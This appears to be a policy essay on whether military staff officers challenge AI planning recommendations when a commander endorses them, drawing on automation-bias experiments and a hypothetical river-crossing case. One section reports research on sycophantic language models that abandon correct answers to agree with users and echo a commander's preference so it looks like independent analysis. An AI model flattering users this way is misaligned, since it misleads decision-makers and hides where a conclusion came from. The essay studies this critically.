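Later military work builds on Horowitz and Kahn's *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023). They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. Each person had five practice rounds with feedback and then judged ten aircraft under a time limit. In most rounds, a supposed teammate, either a human analyst or an AI algorithm, then gave an opinion that was randomly right or wrong, and the person could keep their first answer or switch.

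People switched their answers 23 percent of the time. After AI advice, those with the least background in AI switched about 20 percent of the time, those with a moderate background 25 percent, and those with the most 16 percent. Horowitz and Kahn think that people who know a little about AI overrate it, while people who know a lot understand its limits. But they counted every switch, including those from a wrong answer to a right one, so the 25 percent is not a rate of automation bias.

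*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) compared 236 West Point cadets, who did the same task in May 2025, with 702 people from the original survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where anyone could check the advice against the picture, the cadets switched to a wrong AI answer in 3.9 percent of trials and the civilians in 9.0 percent. These rates include many trials in which the AI's advice was correct, so following it could not lead to an error. In trials with wrong advice, after adjusting for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI, the rates were 8.3 percent for cadets and 18.2 percent for civilians.

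West Point's training may explain the difference, but Kahn and colleagues acknowledge they can't prove it. The academy also selects its cadets, and the civilians answered three years earlier, when fewer people had used a chatbot. A cadet looking at a wing on a screen is also under less pressure than a major in a planning meeting. Nobody in the experiment outranked the cadets or would write their evaluation reports.

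In a larger study, Ryan Shandler, Michael Gross and Yahli Shereshevsky built a replica of an AI system that the Israeli military uses in targeting and ran two experiments with 2,015 serving Israeli military personnel. According to the abstract in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), they found "strong evidence of algorithmic aversion", especially when a strike would cause a lot of collateral damage. Shereshevsky (2026), in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, explains that participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers than from the software, and that more detailed information removed the gap. He doesn't say how large the gap was, and he stresses that this is one study with clear limitations.

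The result is strong evidence against the idea that soldiers approve whatever a machine suggests. It doesn't show that they catch its mistakes, because the study compared two sources of a recommendation rather than good and bad recommendations. The finding would also fit soldiers who trust a human analyst too much and the software slightly less. The task was also an experimental survey, according to the University of Haifa's *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. “Traditional” Decision-Making in Targeting Processes*, so no lives depended on the participants' choices.

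People may pay less attention to a machine when they can see for themselves. In *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues describe Australian experiments in 2024 in which participants decided whether to shoot in simulated battlefield scenes, with or without software that labelled what was on the screen. The labels had no significant effect in straightforward situations where people felt confident in their own perception. A river crossing is different, because the logistics officer can check the fuel sums but can't see how fast the battalion will move on Thursday.

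The aircraft experiments also gave people an advantage that a staff may lack, because everybody had to answer before hearing the advice. When a planning tool drafts the options, the staff may see the tool's answer before forming its own. Wilcox and Metcalf blame one team's trouble in their Army War College war game on anchoring, in which a first answer pulls later judgments towards it. If they are right, a staff that starts from a machine's draft may not match the cadets' low error rate.

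### Rejecting a machine that is right

The logistics officer could also be wrong. Her estimate may rest on an old consumption table, while the software used the battalion's figures from last month. An army that worries only about obedience to machines will miss this possibility, and rejecting a correct recommendation can do just as much harm. In 1988, the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected that output under extreme stress.

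Their measure of this error is less convincing than their measure of automation bias. They report that cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44.4 percent of trials and civilians in 45.1 percent, and conclude that both groups were much more likely to discount good advice than to accept bad advice. These percentages look too high. The cadets' figure comes from 516 trials. But if 236 cadets each had five easy rounds, 44 percent of which came with AI advice, there would be only about 519 trials with advice, including all those in which the AI agreed with the cadet's first answer. They therefore seem to have counted cadets as rejecting the advice even when the cadets were right, heard the AI agree and kept their answer. They do warn that people may keep an answer because they are confident in themselves, not because they distrust the AI.

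*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) gives better evidence that people turn down good advice. Participants chose whether to bet on an algorithm's forecasts or a human's. Those who had watched the algorithm make forecasts were less willing to bet on it than those who hadn't, even though they had seen it outperform the human forecasters. They had also seen it make mistakes, and mistakes made them lose confidence in an algorithm more readily than in a person.

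Some participants in the Israeli study may have made the same error. If the software was as accurate as the intelligence officers, participants who preferred the officers were turning down equally good information. But a soldier who hesitates to approve a deadly strike on a machine's recommendation may also be sensibly cautious.

### What experience and feedback do

Experience with a tool can make people rely on it too much or too little, depending on how it performs while they are getting to know it. Reviewing earlier research, Kahn and colleagues note that people made more errors of automation bias with aids that were always highly accurate than with aids whose accuracy varied. After a tool gets twenty fuel estimates right, staff may stop checking them. But a conspicuous early mistake can put people off a tool that would have helped them.

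Feedback on their own performance seems to help people resist advice. In the nine-country study, people who got every practice round wrong changed their answers after AI advice more than 25 percent of the time, compared with 18 percent of the time for people who got every round right. This difference makes sense if the second group really was better at the task. The finding is less reassuring for a staff officer who feels sure of her judgment but has never compared her estimates with what happened.

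Feedback doesn't eliminate the problem. Wharton researchers Shaw and Nave (2026) gave people reasoning puzzles and the option of asking a chatbot that was secretly set to give right or wrong answers. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, they report that accuracy rose by 25 percentage points when the chatbot was right and fell by 15 when it was wrong, compared with people who had no chatbot. Paying people for correct answers and giving them immediate feedback improved their results, but wrong advice still hurt them. The paper's term for this is "cognitive surrender", and Washington Technology's *The real danger of military AI isn’t killer robots* presents it as a warning to the Pentagon.

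The same figures are also a reason to use the tool. If they held generally, a chatbot that was right more than about three times in eight would raise average accuracy. A headquarters can't rely on averages, though, because one wrong answer about ammunition may do more harm than many right answers about bus timetables do good. It needs to know which kinds of question the tool gets wrong, and it can only learn that by keeping the tool's predictions and comparing them with what happened.

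Explaining the software's recommendations is another possible remedy. In the Israeli study, it reduced aversion and led people to evaluate the recommendations more thoughtfully. But Kahn and colleagues cite research in which explanations that were too simple or hard to follow made misplaced trust more likely, especially among people who knew little about AI. A fuel table with its assumptions listed is probably more useful to the logistics officer than a fluent paragraph on why the crossing is sound.

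### Speaking up after the boss has spoken

Suppose the logistics officer has checked the table and is sure it is wrong. Whether she says so depends partly on how the colonel behaves. The experiments on this are older and mostly civilian.

*A Laboratory Test of Some Implications of Janis's Groupthink Hypothesis* (Flowers, 1977) comes closest to testing the effect of a leader's stated view. Flowers trained some leaders of student groups to announce their preferred solution at the start and others to wait until everyone had spoken. Groups whose leaders waited proposed more solutions and used more of the facts available to them. But those leaders also encouraged discussion, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of the announcement.

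A superior's manner can greatly affect whether people speak up. In *Influence of Surgeon Behavior on Trainee Willingness to Speak Up*, Salazar and colleagues (2014) put 55 medical students through a simulated operation with a senior surgeon who either encouraged or discouraged them from speaking. The surgeon then deliberately made a mistake. Eighty-two percent of the encouraged students spoke up, compared with 30 percent of the others. Medical students are much more junior than a major on a brigade staff, and they had known this surgeon for less than an hour. The logistics officer has more expertise than the students, but she has more to lose because the colonel will judge her potential.

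People seem much more likely to challenge an instruction when they know the subject and can consult a colleague. In *An Experimental Study in Nurse-Physician Relationships* (Hofling and colleagues, 1966), an unknown doctor telephoned nurses and told them to give a patient twice the maximum dose of an unfamiliar drug. Of 22 nurses, 21 were ready to do it before someone stopped them. *Hospital Nurses' Compliance with Medication Overdose Orders* (Rank and Jacobson, 1977) describes a similar experiment in which the nurses knew the drug and could talk to colleagues. Only two of 18 were ready to give it. These studies are an indirect guide, because a doctor's order is stronger than a colonel's remark. But they suggest that the logistics officer is more likely to speak up about fuel than about bridging, and more likely to speak up if she can consult the engineer first.

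Subordinates who speak up may also be ignored. Torrance (1954) gave American bomber crews puzzles to solve together and compared the influence of the pilot, the navigator and the gunner. *Some Consequences of Power Differences on Decision Making* reports that pilots who had the right answer nearly always got the crew to accept it, while gunners who had it failed about a third of the time. The puzzles had nothing to do with flying, so the pilots had no special knowledge of the answer.

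All this fits the Army surveys in which many officers expected bluntness to hurt them. But almost a third of the students whom the surgeon had discouraged still spoke up, so a superior's view didn't always silence people in the experiments.

### When the boss backs the software

The closest evidence on endorsement comes from the aircraft experiments. In some rounds the instructions described the human or AI adviser as having "undergone extensive testing and training", and in others as still being tested. The description did not predict accuracy, because chance determined which advice was right. Yet the cadets switched in 8.5 percent of cases after the reassuring description and in 4.6 percent after the other. The description made almost no difference to the young civilians in the comparison group. In the full nine-country sample, the reassuring description raised switching after AI advice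 by less than two percentage points.

Kahn and colleagues see the cadets' response as a sign of good judgment, and outside the laboratory it usually would be, because tested tools tend to be better. But a sentence of reassurance from the organisation also made future officers more willing to follow an adviser, whether or not its advice was right. The colonel's "That looks right to me" offers similar reassurance, with more authority than a line of instructions. An officer who has learned to trust tested equipment may be especially receptive to it.

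A trusted human can also persuade people in a way that a trusted machine does not. Horowitz and Kahn found that people who did well in the practice rounds were generally less willing to change their answers. The exception was advice from a well-trained human analyst, which people followed about 24 percent of the time however good they were at the task. This finding and the Israeli soldiers' preference for human intelligence officers suggest that the colonel's support could remove some of the suspicion that protects a staff from a bad machine recommendation, though neither study tested that.

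Officers' stated attitudes are consistent with this possibility. In *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023. He used a conjoint experiment, which described imaginary AI systems and varied several features at once to estimate how much each one mattered. The officers trusted AI more when it was precise, served a non-lethal purpose, left humans some control and was subject to international oversight. Lushenko also argues that people come to trust AI partly by watching others use it, and that military leaders set the norms their subordinates follow. This is plausible, but his survey didn't vary what a leader thought of the system, and it measured trust rather than willingness to contradict an output.

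Research on office software offers some evidence about pressure from superiors. Venkatesh and Davis (2000), in *A Theoretical Extension of the Technology Acceptance Model*, followed 156 employees in four organizations that were introducing new systems. Employees' belief that important people expected them to use the system had a direct positive effect on their intention to use it only where use was compulsory, and that effect faded as they gained experience. A general's enthusiasm may therefore matter most in the first months after a tool is introduced. But an officer who uses a planning tool as ordered can still disagree with what it recommends.

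An organization can also endorse a machine through its routines. In 2003 the automated systems of American Patriot missile batteries contributed to two accidents that killed three people. Horowitz and Kahn attribute the accidents partly to faulty identification and partly to an established practice of defaulting to the automated settings. Where that is the practice, an operator who doubts the machine also has to depart from normal procedure to overrule it.

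### The colonel's own view, returned as advice

A commander's endorsement of a language model's recommendation can be more misleading if the model had already skewed its answer toward his views. This tendency, called sycophancy, arises partly because developers train models on people's ratings of their answers, and people tend to like answers that agree with them.

Fanous and colleagues (2025) measured sycophancy in *SycEval* by asking three commercial models questions about mathematics and medicine and then disputing their answers. The models changed their answers to suit the user in about 58 percent of cases. Most of these changes corrected a wrong answer, but in about 15 percent of all cases the model replaced a right answer with a wrong one. The models date from 2024, so these rates are a poor guide to the tools of late 2026. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes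 Dependence*, Cheng and colleagues (2025) compared 11 models with people and found that the models endorsed users' actions about 50 percent more often. Users also rated the flattering answers more highly, which gives developers little commercial reason to remove them.

Agreement can mislead even when every sentence is true. For *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths (2026) asked more than 500 people to discover a hidden rule about sets of numbers with the help of a chatbot. They report that a chatbot with its normal settings mostly produced examples that fitted the rule the person already had in mind. People became more confident but got no closer to the hidden rule. Those who saw examples chosen without regard to their guess found it about five times as often. The paper compares the chatbot's effect with that of "providing people with confirmatory evidence"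 (quoted in Washington Technology).

At the river, the colonel might type, "Compare our options. I'm inclined to go upstream because the road is exposed." The software weights the danger on the road heavily and produces a table that ranks the upstream crossing first. The staff sees the table but not the question, and the colonel then says that the table looks right to him. To the staff, the colonel and the software seem to have reached the same conclusion separately, but the software has only worked out the colonel's inclination in more detail.

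Suppose there are two options, equally likely to be better, and the colonel and the logistics officer each pick the better one 70 percent of the time, with independent errors. If the colonel favours the crossing and the logistics officer favours the road, each option is still equally likely to be better. If software that is just as accurate, and independent of both, also favours the crossing, the chance that the crossing is better rises to 70 percent, and the logistics officer has a good reason to doubt herself. But if the software only repeats the colonel's view, the chances remain even, and its agreement gives her no further reason to doubt herself.

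The software's recommendation will usually depend partly on what the colonel types, and some of that dependence is intended. "Hold the bridge by dawn" is his intent, which the tool must follow to be useful, but "I'm inclined to go upstream" is a preference that the analysis is meant to test. A staff can find out how much the preference mattered by asking the question again without it, and then with a stated preference for the road. If the ranking changes each time, the colonel learns very little from it.

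The finished table hides the problem because it doesn't show who contributed each idea. Morteza Dehghani, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, told Washington Technology that text from language models "washes away signals about who the author is". When a captain briefs the upstream option in the colonel's own words, everyone in the room can guess where it came from, but the same words look like analysis when they appear in a neutral table.

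### An officer, a tool and a commander in one experiment

None of these experiments combines an officer, an AI tool and a commander who endorses the tool's recommendation. Kahn and colleagues describe a similar problem, in which military procedures call for more trust in an algorithm than its accuracy justifies, and suggest that researchers could test it with teams in a laboratory. An army may have run such a study without publishing it.

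Given these separate findings, it is reasonable to expect that a commander's endorsement reduces objections to a bad AI recommendation. It would probably change what officers say more than what they privately think, since the strongest evidence is about people staying silent. But nobody can calculate the size of the effect by combining 8 percent of cadets with 30 percent of medical students, because the people and tasks were too different and an officer's doubts about the software may depend on what the commander has said.

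A commander's endorsement could improve some decisions. If officers distrust a tool that is usually right, a commander who knows its record and shares it may correct that distrust. Officers may also find software easier to contradict than a colleague, because pointing out that its table omits the return journey embarrasses nobody. This advantage shrinks once the colonel has said the table looks right, because correcting the software then means correcting him too.

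An experiment could settle much of this. Serving captains and majors would work as staff officers on a planning problem and privately record which option they preferred and how sure they were. They would then see a recommendation labelled as coming from either an AI tool or another staff officer. In half the groups a colonel would endorse it, and in the other half the colonel would say nothing. Some recommendations would be right and others wrong, and the researchers would randomly assign which ones the colonel endorsed. They would record whether each officer objected aloud and whether the officer's private opinion changed, to distinguish officers who were persuaded from those who still disagreed but said nothing.

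The study would have to be large. Suppose endorsement reduces objections to a wrong recommendation by 15 percentage points more when the recommendation comes from AI. By the usual statistical standards, detecting that difference would take roughly 340 officers in each of four groups, or about 1,350 in all, if each officer saw one case. The Israeli researchers recruited more people than that. The study would also have to include correct recommendations, because otherwise it couldn't distinguish officers who recognize errors from officers who object to everything. Adding those cases would require more officers or several cases for each.

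If the colonel's endorsement reduced dissent equally for plans written by people and by AI, the cause would be rank, and armies could treat it as the familiar problem of candor. If it reduced dissent more for AI plans, that would mean the colonel's support and the AI's apparent independence were reinforcing each other. Telling officers to be braver would then not be enough, because many would believe that two separate judgments contradicted their own.

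## How does the duty to object apply when the commander endorses an AI recommendation?

The experiments suggest that a commander's praise for an AI recommendation makes officers less likely to speak up. A hypothetical case helps to show whether, under doctrine, that praise also excuses their silence.

A brigade has to cross a river at night with heavy vehicles. The staff gives a planning tool the division's order, maps and engineering records, and the tool compares two sites, an old mill and a ferry landing. It ranks the mill first because the approach is shorter and the brigade would be across 40 minutes sooner. At nine in the morning the colonel reads the comparison in front of his staff and says, "The mill. Excellent work." The brigade's engineer officer then checks the tool's sources and finds that its figures for the mill's bank come from a survey 14 months old. The river has flooded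 since. The ferry landing has a concrete ramp, which a flood is less likely to have damaged. The engineer knows that nobody has inspected the mill's bank recently, but not whether it is soft.

There is a simple argument that the colonel's praise changes nothing. Software has no authority to give instructions, so its ranking is a recommendation, as a captain's would be. The colonel hasn't chosen a site yet, and staff officers owe a commander advice until he chooses. The engineer should therefore raise the survey as he would if the colonel had said nothing.

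This describes the duty correctly under both American and British doctrine, because a compliment isn't a stated decision and the age of the survey bears directly on the choice. However, the argument rests on two doubtful assumptions, that everyone can tell praise from a decision and that the engineer can object to software as easily as to a captain's plan.

### When praise works as a decision

"The mill" could mean that the colonel has made his choice. Even if he hasn't, the staff may act as though he had. The operations officer sends a survey party to the mill road, the logistics officer moves fuel towards it, and one battalion receives a warning order to prepare the approach. By noon, switching to the ferry would waste three hours of work. The engineer would then be arguing against a plan the staff had already begun to carry out, although the colonel never formally approved it.

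This happens with plans people write, but software can speed it up. The brigade at Fort Polk had a draft order half an hour after its planners finished talking. If the operations officer takes the colonel's remark as a cue, a complete order naming the mill could be ready by half past nine. It would have no force until the colonel issued it, but most people find a finished document harder to question than a list of options.

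Annett and Giordano argue in *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* that the Pentagon's push for rapid AI adoption reconfigures decision-making authority. In a brigade, the colonel keeps the formal authority. The bigger risk there is that he uses it earlier than he realises, by commenting on an AI recommendation on a screen before every section has spoken at a briefing.

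The engineer can deal with much of this by asking, "Sir, is that your decision, or should we keep comparing the two?" A colonel who only meant to thank the staff will say so, and everybody will hear it. If he has decided, the engineer could still object in private under General Rainey's guidance.

### A recommendation without an author

In some ways software is easier to contradict than a colleague. It outranks nobody, has no career to protect and won't hold a grudge.

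But a captain who had written the comparison could answer questions about it, and he might have admitted that the survey was old and that this had worried him. The tool will also produce an explanation if the engineer asks, but the explanation is more generated text and may not describe how the tool reached its ranking. The UK Government's *Concept information note 4* (2024), on decisions by teams of people and machines, acknowledges problems with how AI systems explain what happens between input and output.

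The American nonconcurrence procedure also assumes that a recommendation has an author who will answer objections. If the staff simply passes on the tool's ranking, nobody is responsible for answering them, and once the colonel has praised the ranking, he is the person most likely to defend it.

Wilcox and Metcalf suggest part of a remedy, though they don't discuss objections. They want staff officers to "own" a problem as if its outcome affected them personally, and software that supports this. A headquarters could apply this by withholding each AI recommendation from the commander until a named officer has checked it and is ready to defend it. The engineer would find it less comfortable to contradict an officer than a machine, but he could argue with that officer before the colonel took a side.

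### Does faster drafting leave more time to object?

The U.S. Army wants COA-GPT, its experimental planning system, to cut planning times from days or hours to seconds. Whether this would help the engineer depends on how the colonel uses the time. If software saves a headquarters six hours, the colonel could use them for more debate, which would give the staff more time to object. The colonel could also give the hours to the battalions, one of which might send somebody to look at the bank. Attacking six hours earlier would leave less time for either, but it may still be the best choice if the enemy is digging in.

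Faster drafting doesn't make checking faster. Scouts might need two hours to reach the mill, test the bank and report back, whether the staff compared the sites in a day or a minute. A headquarters that sets its timetable by the speed of its software will therefore tend to drop the checks that take longest. The staff may also have more to check, since a tool that offers ten sites instead of two needs reliable bank data for all ten.

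Captains in the brigade at Fort Polk told the Modern War Institute that AI had freed time for judgment, but the brigade still spent about 23 hours on each order. If the commander had used the same tools to demand an order in six hours, his section chiefs might have had no time to catch the wrong travel times.

### Does an objection look like resistance to AI?

The engineer may also worry that doubting the tool will look like opposing the department's policy. In January 2026 the Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, issued a strategy memorandum under Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's name directing the department to become an "AI-first" fighting force (Department of War, 2026). The memo requires the department to measure how fast projects deploy AI and how much people use it, and to review funding for exercises that don't meaningfully include it. It also says that the risks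 of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Lieutenant Sean Courtney, a Navy engineering officer, reads the memo as an "unambiguous mandate" for adoption at wartime speed (Courtney, in *The AI Acquisition Nexus*).

The memo promises a wartime approach to "blockers", which it lists as obstacles to sharing data, testing and certifying software, contracting and hiring, along with other policies that slow experiments. The list doesn't cover a question about a riverbank. Hegseth used broader language in a speech that month, promising the same approach to "people and policies that block this progress". Lopez's *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, the department's own report of the speech, calls these people "naysayers". But Hegseth's examples were again data sharing, software approval, testing and contracts.

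The memo even gives the engineer some support. It calls for operators to try AI systems and for developers to gather feedback "within days not years", and a report that the tool relied on an old survey is that sort of feedback. A brigade that consults the tool, finds the fault and crosses at the ferry has used AI as much as one that accepts the first answer. But a usage figure counts both brigades equally, so the officer who finds the fault gets no credit for it.

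Most officers won't read the memo this closely, so the engineer should choose his words with care. He should say "The survey behind this ranking is 14 months old," which keeps the discussion on the river, rather than "We can't trust this thing," which shifts it to the tool and could start an unnecessary argument about AI. An officer who does think the headquarters should stop using the tool should raise that separately, preferably not on the day of a crossing. A British engineer can also point out that the British Army expects leaders to regard an offer of challenge as loyal.

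### What official policy says about questioning AI output

The January memo doesn't tell users how to question an AI output or mention staff objections. It does order benchmarks for "model objectivity", because the department wants models that give "objectively truthful responses to user prompts". The stated purpose is to exclude models with ideological tuning, which is unrelated to the age of a survey. Still, an officer who hears that a model has passed an official test of objectivity may trust its answers about rivers more than the test justifies.

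Older Pentagon principles are more useful to the engineer. The captains at Fort Polk cite the department's framework for responsible AI, under which systems must be traceable, reliable and governable, and people remain accountable for how they use them. The traceability requirement gives him grounds to ask where the bank figures came from. But the memo also requires the department's AI office to align existing AI guidance with the new strategy, so it isn't clear how much weight the older principles still have.

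The Army's planning doctrine seems to offer little so far. The captains write that FM 5-0, the planning manual, "will eventually require" a chapter on staff work with AI, which implies it had none when they wrote. Stenson's *Army Embraces AI to Speed Knowledge to Force* reports that Richard Creed, who heads the Army's doctrine directorate, said people would review the accuracy of every line a language model produces for doctrine. This is easier for writers who spend months on a manual than for a staff with a day to plan a crossing.

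Admiral Pierre Vandier, NATO's Supreme Allied Commander for Transformation, said people need "to be able to critique what we see from AI". But in March 2026 Washington Technology reported "scant evidence" that the Pentagon was acting to keep its AI users sharp, or even monitoring how AI affected them.

The British Ministry of Defence's directive *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (JSP 936, 2024) explicitly covers software for developing courses of action. It distinguishes what people *must* do from what they *should* do. They *must* label products made with AI. When AI gives an operator "advice", someone *should* identify other sources of information and their origins, so that people can see how much influence the AI may have. The directive also warns that believable but wrong output from a language model could mislead people into poor decisions.

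Two other rules are relevant to the mill. Defence organisations must create a culture in which people of any rank feel safe to discuss potential problems with an AI system. This rule appears in a passage on bias and harm, but its wording would cover an engineer with doubts about a survey. The directive's section on machine-learning data also requires teams to record where data came from and to keep control of all data that influences an AI's output. This seems to apply to the records that a planning tool uses. If so, the headquarters should already know the survey's date when a British engineer asks for it.

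However, the directive mostly treats concerns about AI as a matter for developers, risk owners and ethics officials. Its rules on ethics, governance and human-AI teams neither set out what a staff officer should do when a commander favours a doubtful output nor require the commander to reply. The Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025) describes an ethics panel that offers "scrutiny and challenge", but the panel examines principles and policies, not a brigade's choice of crossing site. The directive's second part isn't public, according to *Supporting Resources*, a page accompanying an AI ethics tool. A British engineer would have to use the directive to question the data and the Army's guide on challenge to request a reasoned answer.

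### Does a tool with a better record deserve deference?

The colonel might reply that the tool has chosen crossing sites better than his engineers have. This is a strong argument. The Ministry of Defence accepts that nobody may be able to explain a particular AI decision, and says that what matters is how well the system performs. A commander who rejected a good tool whenever an officer felt uneasy would make worse decisions and could lose lives.

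Suppose the tool has picked the better of two sites in 90 of 100 past cases, the engineer picks the better one 70 percent of the time, and their errors are independent. The tool is right and the engineer wrong in 27 percent of all cases (0.9 × 0.3), and the reverse happens in 7 percent (0.1 × 0.7), so the tool is right in about four of every five disagreements. If the engineer has only a general feeling that the mill is a bad idea, the colonel should follow the tool.

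But suppose that only ten of those 100 cases relied on surveys more than a year old, as this one does, and that the tool was right in five of them. If the engineer is still right 70 percent of the time in such cases, the colonel should listen to him. Ten cases are too few to prove that the engineer is more reliable here, but they are enough to justify sending somebody to look at the bank. British policy similarly warns against expecting AI to be reliable outside the conditions it was designed for.

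Headquarters will find it hard to compile such a record. A brigade that crosses at the mill never learns how a crossing at the ferry would have gone, so most of the evidence will have to come from exercises and simulations. The 90 percent record may also belong to an older model than the one now giving advice, because the Department of War wants the latest models in use within 30 days of their public release.

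Someone also has to decide what makes a recommendation right. Gallitelli (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process*, warns against relying too much on numbers and cites the American practice of measuring progress in Vietnam by counting enemy dead. Units exaggerated the counts to please their superiors, and a later study found that only 2 percent of American commanders considered them an effective measure of success. A planning tool could score well on crossing times, which are easy to measure, but badly on whether the brigade was fit to fight when it arrived.

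An officer who disagrees with a tool that has a good record should therefore try to show why the record doesn't fit the case. The engineer can do this without explaining how the model works. He can point to the dates of the survey and of the floods since then, and bring a recent aerial photograph if there is one. He can also ask someone to rerun the comparison assuming the mill's bank is soft. If the mill still comes first, the survey's age may not matter much, but if the ferry comes first, the recommendation depends on a fact nobody has checked. He should also work out the crossing times himself, given the Army War College's trouble with AI arithmetic.

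He may also be able to show that a small doubt is enough. If the bank is firm, the mill saves 40 minutes. Suppose that if it is soft, the brigade would have to lay matting and tow vehicles out, finishing six hours later than at the ferry. At a one-in-ten chance of a soft bank, the expected gain from choosing the mill (0.9 × 40 minutes) and the expected loss (0.1 × 360 minutes) are both 36 minutes. If the chance is any higher, the ferry is faster on average. The colonel may have other reasons to prefer the mill, but he can't dismiss the objection just because the bank is probably firm.

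No one should need any of this evidence before speaking up. If the engineer notices the date five minutes before the decision, he should say so and let the colonel judge how much it matters.

### Following the invented case to the riverbank

At a quarter past nine, the engineer asks whether the colonel has decided. The colonel says he hasn't and will choose at noon. Under Rainey's guidance, an American engineer can raise the survey in front of the staff. A British engineer has a duty to raise it, perhaps in private, while the colonel can still easily change course. By either standard, the engineer shouldn't wait until noon. The colonel sends scouts, but enemy fire keeps them away from the bank.

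At noon the engineer tells the colonel that his section can't confirm that the bank at the mill will carry heavy vehicles, and recommends the ferry. The colonel chooses the mill anyway, because the enemy can see the ferry landing and would shell the brigade there. The tool's comparison omitted this risk, and the engineer hadn't considered it either. Only the British guide asks a commander to explain such a decision, but an American colonel would be sensible to do the same, because the explanation shows the engineer that his point was considered.

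The engineer notes his doubt in his section's running estimate and then supports the plan. He moves matting and recovery vehicles towards the front of the column and proposes switching to the ferry if, for example, two vehicles get stuck in the first half hour. The Marine Corps would want him to support the mill as if he had chosen it himself. The matting is consistent with that, because a careful officer who had chosen the mill would want it there too. The colonel is responsible for the choice, and the tool's recommendation would excuse him no more than a captain's would.

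At two in the morning, the first heavy vehicle sinks to its axles. Reporting this doesn't reopen the argument, because it is a new fact. Under both armies' doctrine, the battalion commander on the bank can use disciplined initiative to try firmer ground a short distance away. Sending the whole brigade to the ferry would affect other units and expose them to shelling, so if the radio works, he should ask the colonel first. If it doesn't, he may have to act alone on what the colonel can't know. The British Army would call this intelligent disobedience if it contravened the order. The engineer can advise him but, as a staff officer, can't order the move.

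If the bank holds, the engineer has no grounds for diverting anybody, however uneasy he feels. The headquarters should also be careful about running the tool again during the crossing. If nobody has added the stuck vehicle to its data, the tool may rank the mill first again from the old survey, and a tired duty officer could mistake the repeated result for independent confirmation. An updated model could also rank the ferry first using the same data. That might be a reason to check the plan, but it wouldn't entitle anyone to depart from the order, because nothing would have changed at the river.

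### Proposals and what they would cost

RUSI, a London defence think tank, argues that the hardest and perhaps most important problem in trusting military AI is the organisation around it, and that AI will work poorly in command unless decision-making institutions change too. Several small changes could make objections like the engineer's easier. The times given here are rough estimates, since nobody seems to have published measurements.

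The least demanding change would be to make a rule of Wilcox and Metcalf's advice to think before consulting the software. Each section head would write a few lines giving a preferred option and a main worry before anyone opened the tool's comparison. With all the sections working at once, this would take about ten minutes. The engineer might have written "Will the banks carry heavy vehicles?", and somebody would then have looked for the survey's date before the colonel praised any option.

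Ten minutes is very little in a 23-hour planning cycle, but commanders may resent the delay when software produces options in seconds. Officers may also cling to their own first answer and reject a better one from the tool, and their notes won't be fully independent if AI drafted the mission analysis they read. Of the proposals, this still seems to offer the most benefit for the effort, although the evidence for it comes mainly from a few war games.

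A headquarters could also state when the decision will be made. The captains at Fort Polk want to set limits on AI use in standing procedures. Those procedures could also say that a commander's remarks about an option are guidance until a set time. This would take one sentence in the procedures and one line on the timetable. A colonel who wants to decide sooner would have to say so, which is a small loss of freedom. The rule would prevent misunderstandings, but it wouldn't help an engineer who knows the colonel hasn't decided and is still afraid to contradict him.

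The captains also propose named validators, officers responsible for checking each type of product. This could make objecting much easier. An engineer who must sign for the bank data can decline until he has seen a newer survey, which takes less courage than volunteering a criticism because checking the data is his assigned job. But officers may sign out of habit, as many did with the counselling dates on their evaluation forms.

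Recording objections would extend the existing practice of nonconcurrence to plans that a staff writes quickly with AI. Each entry could have four lines: the doubtful fact, its effect on the plan, the check that would settle it and the commander's answer. This would take the objector about five minutes and the commander about one. Someone would also have to store the entries securely and later add what happened. After a year or two, the headquarters would begin to have the record it needs before it can sensibly defer to its AI tool.

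Such a log would name the objector, which could put their career at risk, and some officers would fill it with defensive warnings. Requiring it only for AI-derived plans would also be a mistake, because the same four lines would work just as well for a plan that a captain wrote. An AI-only rule would give commanders extra paperwork each time they used the software and make an objection to AI look like a special kind of offence.

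Protecting objectors in evaluation reports is the hardest change to make work. Gary Allen, the British battalion commander who criticised the Army's model of followers, wants annual reports to reward good ones. An American version might forbid a rater to mark an officer down for a recorded objection, and let the officer request an outside review. Each review could take several hours and a file of evidence but would rarely prove anything, because the cap on top marks makes reprisal hard to detect. Some officers might also file objections shortly before their reports were due, to have grounds for a complaint.

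It would be easier to ask about the commander's behaviour. The U.S. Army already surveys the peers and subordinates of officers who want to command. It could add a question on how the candidate responds to doubts about a plan, including one that software recommended. This would take each person another minute and require no new form. It would be too late to influence a colonel who already commands a brigade, but officers hoping to succeed him would have a reason to start asking how old the data behind a recommendation is.
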